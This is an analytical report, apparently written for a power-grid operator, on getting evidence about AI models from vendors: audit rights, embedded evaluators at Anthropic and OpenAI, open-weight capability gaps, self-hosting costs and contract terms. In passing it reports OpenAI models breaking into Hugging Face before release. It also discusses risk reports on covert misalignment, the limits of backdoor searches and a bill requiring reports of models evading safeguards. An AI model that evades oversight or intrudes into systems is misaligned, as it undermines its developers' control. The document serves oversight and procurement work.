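A vendor chooses what to put in its SOC 2 report. Banks in the EU have stronger rights under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. If a bank relies on a technology supplier for a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The supplier must cooperate with on-site inspections, and the contract must provide for a transition period if the bank leaves.

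Under the rules, vendors can propose another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. Banks can also share an audit or use the vendor's certificates. A SOC 2 report is therefore a useful start, but for critical functions banks cannot rely indefinitely on certificates alone.

DORA also lets EU authorities supervise the most important suppliers directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on it. A supplier that refuses to provide information or admit inspectors can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

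US banks have to negotiate more of this themselves. A 1962 law lets regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks, but doesn't give banks the same right. Guidance from 2023 advises banks to consider audit rights when they negotiate contracts. In 2011 guidance on models, regulators told banks to validate the models they bought as well as the ones they built. If a vendor kept a model's workings secret, the bank was to rely more on testing how the outputs responded to different inputs and comparing the model with others. In April 2026 regulators replaced that guidance with a version that excludes generative AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. A US bank that uses a hosted language model can still apply the general principles, but has no model guidance written specifically for that use.

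The EU's AI Act gives its regulator, the AI Office, the right to audit the models themselves. RUSI explains that the office can demand documents from developers and evaluate their models, with outside experts if it wishes. The grid operator could send the office a complaint but couldn't order an evaluation.

Neither DORA nor the US bank rules cover a grid operator, but the operator can still ask for the clauses the vendor already gives European banks, which is easier than asking for something new. An audit right is most useful for questions with a definite answer, such as which stack version handled a given request. It would help much less with finding a backdoor, because an auditor at the vendor's office would face the same technical limits as teams that have searched for backdoors with full access to the weights.

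### Evaluators inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, outside evaluators have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, with access that few customers could negotiate. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model misses too much. A model can do harm before its release, as happened with the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring, which an outsider with API access can't examine.

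METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 through an API before the model's June launch, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did so well that the results couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities.

#### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. However, it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

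METR gave its best-known verdict on Anthropic five days later, without using the new access. METR's reviewers had agreed to the work before the announcement and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report from August. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked their review but did neither.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case through eight claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Two of the claims are that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.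 They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier Anthropic report about the risk of models automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence Anthropic presented. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", which an ordinary reader of the report would have had little chance of catching.

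The first assessment with high access followed on November 5 and covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. They also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

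A reader has to trust METR's judgment about the missing evidence, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed it and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. Common Criteria customers get less information, since the public summary needn't list what the vendor withdrew during the evaluation.

#### Four assessors at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Mowshowitz (2026) collected the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the assessors also published accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

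| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish what employees say, unless it can establish the point independently |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards good answers | The first phase covers that run only |
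| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks; can't publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Both Apollo and Transluce can explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It accepts no payment from OpenAI apart from computing, equipment and office space, which removes one of the pressures on certification laboratories. However, OpenAI still approves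 which Transluce staff can take part.

In an earlier, minor redaction in 2025, OpenAI asked METR to delete a reference to a confidential draft. METR (2025) disclosed the deletion and kept its conclusions. A delay in publication could matter more to customers. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles that OpenAI published in September give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, but customers would be using the faulty model in the meantime.

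Critics had expected more, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that the assessments were very narrow in scope and that nobody could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

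For the grid operator, these assessments are the best independent evidence available about how the two vendors monitor their models and how far to trust their risk reports. They mostly cover catastrophic risks, such as a model undermining its developer's controls. None tests whether a model can sort security alerts or whether the API serves the version a customer bought. The operator could reasonably prefer a vendor that lets evaluators publish criticism, but it would still have to run all its own tests.

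### A reporting duty for Pentagon suppliers

US senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand want the Defense Department to receive some of this information directly. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes their bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, which would apply to companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more with the department, subject to some other conditions. The department would have 180 days to write the regulations.

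The companies would have to report who has access to their model weights and training, what security measures they use, and any theft or sabotage. They would also have to report cases in which models had evaded safeguards or taken worrying actions unprompted. They would certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete. They would report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovering it, and a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was material.

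The bill was a proposal in the Senate when Vincent reported on it on October 8, 2026, and it isn't law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the senators will have to introduce it again.

The 90-day certificates would still be the vendor's statements about itself. They would be more useful than the software attestation form that the government dropped in January, because they would cover specific incidents and the vendor would have to renew them. A more basic weakness is that the deadlines start only when the company discovers the problem. Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August, and a 72-hour deadline wouldn't have made it look sooner.

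The grid operator could put similar deadlines in its own contract. The contract should also require searching stored records whenever a related incident is discovered, and preserving the operator's own technical records as soon as it reports a suspected intrusion.

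## Weighing the options for one buyer

The grid operator wants a model for three tasks. Its press office would use one to draft outage notices and consultation papers. Its security team would use one to sort alerts inside the control network, which runs the substations and has no connection to the internet. Its software engineers would use one to search the operator's own code for security flaws.

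The evidence the operator can get depends mostly on the hosting arrangement and hardly at all on the task. But the press office could ignore some gaps in the evidence that might be disastrous in a control room, so the operator may need more than one arrangement.

### The best evidence for each claim

The table shows whether the buyer or an independent party can check each claim. "Vendor" means the operator has only a statement from the vendor, developer or host.

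| Claim | Closed model, hosted API | Open-weight model, third party's machines | Open-weight model, self-hosted | Closed model, isolated deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin: who published the files | Vendor | Buyer for the public files; vendor that the host uses them | Buyer | Vendor |
| Origin: training data | Vendor | Vendor, except for a few fully open models | Vendor, except for a few fully open models | Vendor |
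| Identity | Vendor; buyer can detect some later changes | Buyer, by statistical tests | Buyer, by hash | Buyer for changes since delivery, if the contract allows; vendor for what arrived |
| Behaviour on ordinary inputs | Buyer, until the vendor changes something | Buyer, until the host changes something | Buyer | Buyer |
| Behaviour on hidden triggers | Vendor, plus weak tests by the buyer | Buyer, in part, on a downloaded copy | Buyer, in part | Vendor, plus weak tests by the buyer |
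| Control of change | Vendor | Vendor | Buyer | Buyer, if the contract lets it approve updates |
| Records | Buyer for requests and answers; independent for how the vendor handles its copies | Buyer for requests and answers; often only vendor for the host's copies | Buyer | Buyer, or whoever runs the environment |

The only entry marked "independent" refers to reports such as SOC 2, which the vendor pays for. Government institutes test what models can do, but they don't confirm which model an API serves to a particular customer.

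Self-hosting gives the operator the strongest evidence on nearly everything except training data. But if the model is mediocre, that evidence may only confirm that it misses intrusions.

### What would do the most harm

The operator can rank the five claims by how much damage it would suffer if each proved false:

| Rank | Public documents | Alerts on the control network | Searching code |
|---|---|---|---|
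| 1 | Behaviour | Control of change | Records |
| 2 | Records | Behaviour | Behaviour |
| 3 | Control of change | Origin | Origin |
| 4 | Identity | Identity | Identity |
| 5 | Origin | Records | Control of change |

The press office's main risk is publishing a false statement, such as a notice that a power line is dead when it is live. An editor who knows the facts can catch such errors under any of the four arrangements, so this risk rules none of them out. Confidentiality matters little because most of the text will soon be public, and if the service stops, the staff can write the notices themselves. Cost hardly matters either. Five hundred documents a year at 20,000 tokens each come to 10 million tokens, which would cost $250 even at a high price of $25 per million. The press office should use a hosted API and choose the model whose drafts need the least editing.

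On the control network, the operator's first priority is controlling changes to the model. A vendor that could update the model from outside would need a connection into the network, and an intruder could use the same connection to reach the substations. Such an intrusion could do far more harm than one missed alert. The operator therefore has to rule out the hosted API, the third-party host, and any closed model on its own premises that the vendor manages remotely, as Google does with the connected form of its product. That leaves a self-hosted open-weight model and a fully disconnected closed model.

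The worst outcome for the code search is a leak, because the search lists flaws that the operator hasn't fixed yet, and anyone with a copy would know where to attack. A model that misses a flaw leaves the operator no worse off, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof that the code is safe. Control over model changes matters least because a search can usually wait a week.

The operator can rule out any service that stores its traffic for 30 days and any host whose staff can read its requests. A hosted API with zero retention remains an option only if the operator is willing to trust the vendor's word. The operator might do so for the code behind its billing website, but not for the software that opens and closes circuit breakers.

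### How far open-weight models trail

For the alerts and the code, the operator needs to know how much ability it gives up by choosing an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects similar measurements.

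| Measured by | Ability | Published | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index of many benchmarks | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | 70 tasks that test specific hacking skills | July 2026 | 4 months (GLM-5.2) |
| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | July 2026 | Just under 7 months (GLM-5.2) |
| Epoch AI | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
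| Epoch AI | Index of hacking ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |

CAISI's estimate of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is longer than any of these, partly because it concerns a different model and uses different tests.

A buyer who wants the best available model would care how much better the newest closed model is, which a lag in months doesn't show. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one general index, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

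The difference can be very large on hard tasks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, never reached the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, while the leading closed models reached it in 20 cases on average. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

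However, the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the grid operator would need a less restricted version of a closed model to get its full benefit. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

Spotting a flaw is also easier than exploiting it. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), security expert Alex Stamos argued in June that Chinese open-weight models were not far behind Fable 5 at analysing flaws. Analysing flaws is closer to what the operator's engineers need, though Stamos's claim is an opinion, not a measurement.

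For everyday writing, the gap may have nearly closed. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8 and ranked above it for text on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). This ranking is useful to the press office, but it doesn't measure how well a model recognizes an intrusion.

An operator that has to avoid Chinese models has fewer good options, and independent scores for the newest American and European models are scarce. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of tax work, the American open-weight models Reflection Beam 1.0, Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 1.2%, 0.4% and 0.4%, and France's Mistral Large 3 scored zero. But DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored 1.2% and the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, so the test was too hard to separate them. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the American Inkling 2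 Mini a score of 20 on its general index, where GLM-5.2 had scored 51 in June. Inkling 2 Mini is a small model, so its score is weak evidence of what larger American models can do.

Older figures from Epoch AI allow a cleaner comparison. In summer 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored about 9 points below GPT-5, which came out the same week. A Chinese Qwen model released 13 days before GPT-5 scored about 4 points below it. Avoiding Chinese models roughly doubled the gap then, although the margins of error overlapped.

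None of these tests involves sorting alerts, so the operator can use them to choose two or three candidates but then has to run its own tests.

### A year of self-hosting

Suppose the operator compared self-hosting with an API for its 2,000 alerts a day, leaving aside the rule against outside connections. Each alert is about 8 kilobytes, or 2,000 tokens, so the model would process 1.46 billion tokens a year.

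API prices vary a lot. At advertised prices, AISI paid about $85 for a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus, or 85 cents per million tokens. Its agents probably reread the same text many times, and vendors usually discount repeated text, so a single alert would cost more per token. At a deliberately high $25 per million tokens, the bill would be $36,500 a year.

The hardware for self-hosting depends on the size of the model. Inkling has 975 billion weights, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, and would take up 975 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. Eight accelerators (the specialized processors that run AI models) with 192 gigabytes of memory each could hold it with room to spare. Assume that an accelerator costs $4 an hour. On an isolated network, where the operator can't rent machines in a cloud, that figure stands for the purchase price, power and cooling, spread over the machine's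 life. A year then costs

8 accelerators × $4 × 8,760 hours = $280,320

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at 4 bits per weight, it would nearly fill the memory of the eight accelerators, so the operator would probably need 16, which would cost $560,640.

The remaining figures are also assumptions. Self-hosting takes two specialists at $200,000 each, while an API takes half of one specialist's time. A full evaluation of one version costs $100,000, including staged attacks. The self-hoster evaluates one version a year, while the API customer evaluates two because vendors retire old versions.

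| Yearly cost | Hosted API | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|
| API charges | $36,500 | – |
| Accelerators | – | $280,320 |
| Staff | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Evaluation | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $336,500 | $780,320 |

Self-hosting costs $443,820 more, or about 61 cents per alert. A second set of accelerators, in case the first fails, would add another $280,320.

Changing the hourly price doesn't alter the result. Self-hosting would still cost $500,000 with free accelerators, or $380,320 with no specialists. The result depends most on the load. At $25 per million tokens, the API becomes more expensive than self-hosting at about 19 billion tokens a year, which is 13 times the operator's load and which the same eight accelerators should be able to handle. At AISI's 85 cents, that would take almost 400 times the operator's load.

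Two smaller changes together would also make self-hosting cheaper than the API. A model with about 30 billion weights fits on one accelerator, which costs $35,040 a year. If the operator's existing staff could look after it in the same half-time post, self-hosting would cost $235,040, about $101,000 less than the API. The operator should test a small model before buying hardware for a large one.

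Open-weight models are usually cheaper through an API too, but estimates of the saving differ. In April, Artificial Analysis put the prices of three leading open-weight models at between one-sixth and half those of comparable closed models, while Tunguz found in July that the median open-weight model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2. On a bill of $36,500, neither saving would make up for a noticeable increase in missed intrusions.

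Self-hosting costs an extra $443,820. If analysts cost $100 an hour, sorting a day's alerts by hand costs about $6,700, so the extra money would pay for about 67 days of manual sorting. If the operator were worried only about a suspended API, it would do better to keep some analysts on call. Self-hosting is worth the money on the control network because it avoids the outside connection and keeps the alerts in the building.

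### Choosing for the alerts and the code

The operator still has to choose a model for the alerts, either its own open-weight model or a disconnected closed one. It should test both on the same labelled alerts. If the open-weight model misses 1 in 1,000 intrusion alerts and the closed one misses 1 in 2,000, then with two intrusion alerts a day, the closed one would prevent about one miss every three years. Telling those rates apart would also take far more tests than the operator has planned.

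With a difference that small, self-hosting is the better choice because the operator can inspect the files, reproduce old answers exactly and change supplier. If the closed model catches several staged attacks that the open-weight one misses, the operator should take the closed model, but only if the vendor lets it approve every update. The operator would also need a price from the vendor to compare with its own $780,320.

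One of two ways to run the code search is on the alert sorter's accelerators, which would be idle most of the time because 1.46 billion tokens a year averages only 46 a second. The operator could copy its control software onto the isolated network and search it there, pausing the search whenever alerts pile up. Nothing would leave the building, and the accelerators would cost nothing extra.

For less sensitive code, the operator should use the strongest closed model it can get, under zero-retention terms. At AISI's prices, searching 200 programs with 100 million tokens each would cost $17,000 with Opus and about $9,200 with GLM-5.2 through an API. The extra $7,800 is worth paying because attackers use open-weight models too. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack. If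 closed models are several months ahead, the operator has those months to find and fix flaws before anyone with a downloaded model can find them, so it should fix them quickly.

### The 2026 argument over open weights

The operator's plan depends on open-weight models remaining legal and available, which US politicians and companies argued about all summer. Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organizations replied with an open letter on July 24, according to the first version of NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 235 signatories by August 2, and Microsoft later counted more than 270.

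The final text, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that open weights let customers keep control of their data, adapt models to their needs and avoid dependence on one provider. It also argues that a few closed models would be single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. It acknowledges that nobody can recall weights after release, and that modified copies are hard to trace. Many signatories have a commercial interest because they sell chips, hosting or software for open-weight models, but OpenAI and Google also signed. OpenAI's signature was a surprise because, two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described it as opposing open models.

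Anthropic didn't sign. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, criticized the company, according to *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* (Revell, 2026). *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Anthropic had argued much the same case in June, when the government forced it to withdraw Fable 5.

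Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement the company published on July 27. He wrote that Anthropic had never sought a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He agreed that they strengthen competition and give customers more control. His main concern was that authoritarian governments could build more powerful AI than the United States, whether or not they published the weights. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports, action against companies that copy American models' abilities on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

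Amodei disagreed with the letter about who benefits from wide access. He argued that an attacker might use a model to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted to settle such questions by testing models before release. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI made a similar point about hacking in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He said a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

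Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, suspect that closed-model companies want rules that keep out competitors. Anthropic would gain if regulators made open release harder. But the suspicion is much more plausible for a ban than for tests that would also apply to Anthropic's own models and exempt less capable models.

The two sides mostly disagree about how published weights affect the rest of the world. The operator's decision has almost no effect on that, because an attacker can download the same files either way. Both sides agree that a customer with the weights has more control, which is what matters most to the operator.

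Some defence commentators think control should decide the matter. James Marks, a retired US Army major general, argues in *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems* (2026) that no commander would accept a weapon or a communications network with a single point of failure. He warns that the provider of a closed model can change it or restrict access overnight, and favours open-weight models that the military can run, audit and adapt itself. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a local model keeps working when the cloud or the link to it fails.

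Marks's warning is right about hosted APIs but goes too far for isolated deployments, since the Pentagon's copies of Claude kept working during its dispute with Anthropic. He also expects a lot from audits, though access to the weights has helped auditors only modestly in experiments and doesn't reveal the training data.

One objection to both open and closed models concerns their training data. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, doubt that armed forces should use commercial models for intelligence, surveillance and targeting at all. Builders of military and safety-critical systems normally have to trace every component to its source. Nobody can do that for a model trained on billions of web pages and the ratings of unknown workers, any of whom might have planted malicious data. The paper also warns that personal data in commercial models could help an adversary pick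 targets. It concludes that armed forces may have to keep their AI systems separate from commercial models, but accepts that a model built only for the military would still make mistakes.

Open weights don't answer this objection, but supporters of operational control could reply that armed forces already use components they can't fully trace, and limit the harm by restricting what those components can do. That reply is reasonable for a model that sorts alerts for people to review. It is much weaker for targeting, where a mistake can kill someone before anyone notices. On the grid, the closest equivalent is a model that can disconnect a substation by itself, and the operator should not allow that under any of the four arrangements.

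### Contract terms for the weakest claim

Buyers sometimes pay a lot for the right to change supplier. The US Army chose a new assault aircraft over a rival bid that was $3.6 billion lower, CSIS reports, because the winner offered full access to the technical data needed for maintenance. CSIS uses the case to argue for open-weight models, which any qualified company can maintain. The operator can also apply the idea to its contracts, by paying for the terms that would be hardest to obtain after something goes wrong:

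- With a hosted API, the weakest claim is control of change. The vendor should keep a pinned version running for at least as long as the operator needs to approve its successor, plus two months. It should give notice before it changes filters or routing, and mark every answer that came from a different model.
- With a third-party host, the weakest claim is identity. The contract should name the exact revision of the weights, the precision and the prompt template. It should permit statistical audits, and let the operator leave without penalty if the host fails two in a row.
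- With self-hosting, the weakest claim is origin. If a supplier adapts or supports the model, it should guarantee its list of earlier models, and hand over its training data and settings so that another company can take over.
- With an isolated deployment, the weakest claim is behaviour on hidden triggers, because the operator can't examine the weights. The vendor should let an independent laboratory search them for backdoors under a nondisclosure agreement. The contract should also let the operator check the files' hashes every month, and keep using the model for a year after the contract ends.

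A large vendor may refuse some of these terms to a single customer, so the operator should decide in advance which ones it will not sign without. No contract can protect the operator from a government order like the one that stopped Fable 5.

### A fallback that already works

The operator therefore needs to keep a fallback model ready on its own machines to handle the alerts. The fallback should have a different developer and base model, so that the two models are less likely to miss the same intrusions. If the main model is Chinese, the fallback should come from another country in case a ban on Chinese models takes effect. The operator should check the fallback's hashes whenever it checks the main model's.

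The fallback can be somewhat worse, because the operator will use it only briefly. Ruling out a miss rate of 1 in 500 takes 1,497 clean tests, half as many as for 1 in 1,000. At a miss rate of 1 in 500, a model has about an 11% chance of missing at least one of the 60 intrusion alerts that would arrive in a month, compared with 6% at 1 in 1,000. If that is too high, analysts can recheck a larger share of the alerts until the main model returns.

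For the code search, the open-weight model on the isolated network can take over if the hosted one starts refusing requests or becomes unavailable. The press office needs only an account with a second vendor as a backup.

Twice a year, the security team should switch the live alerts to the fallback for a day without warning the analysts. If someone has changed the alert format since the last drill, the live alerts may fail even though a test file still loads.
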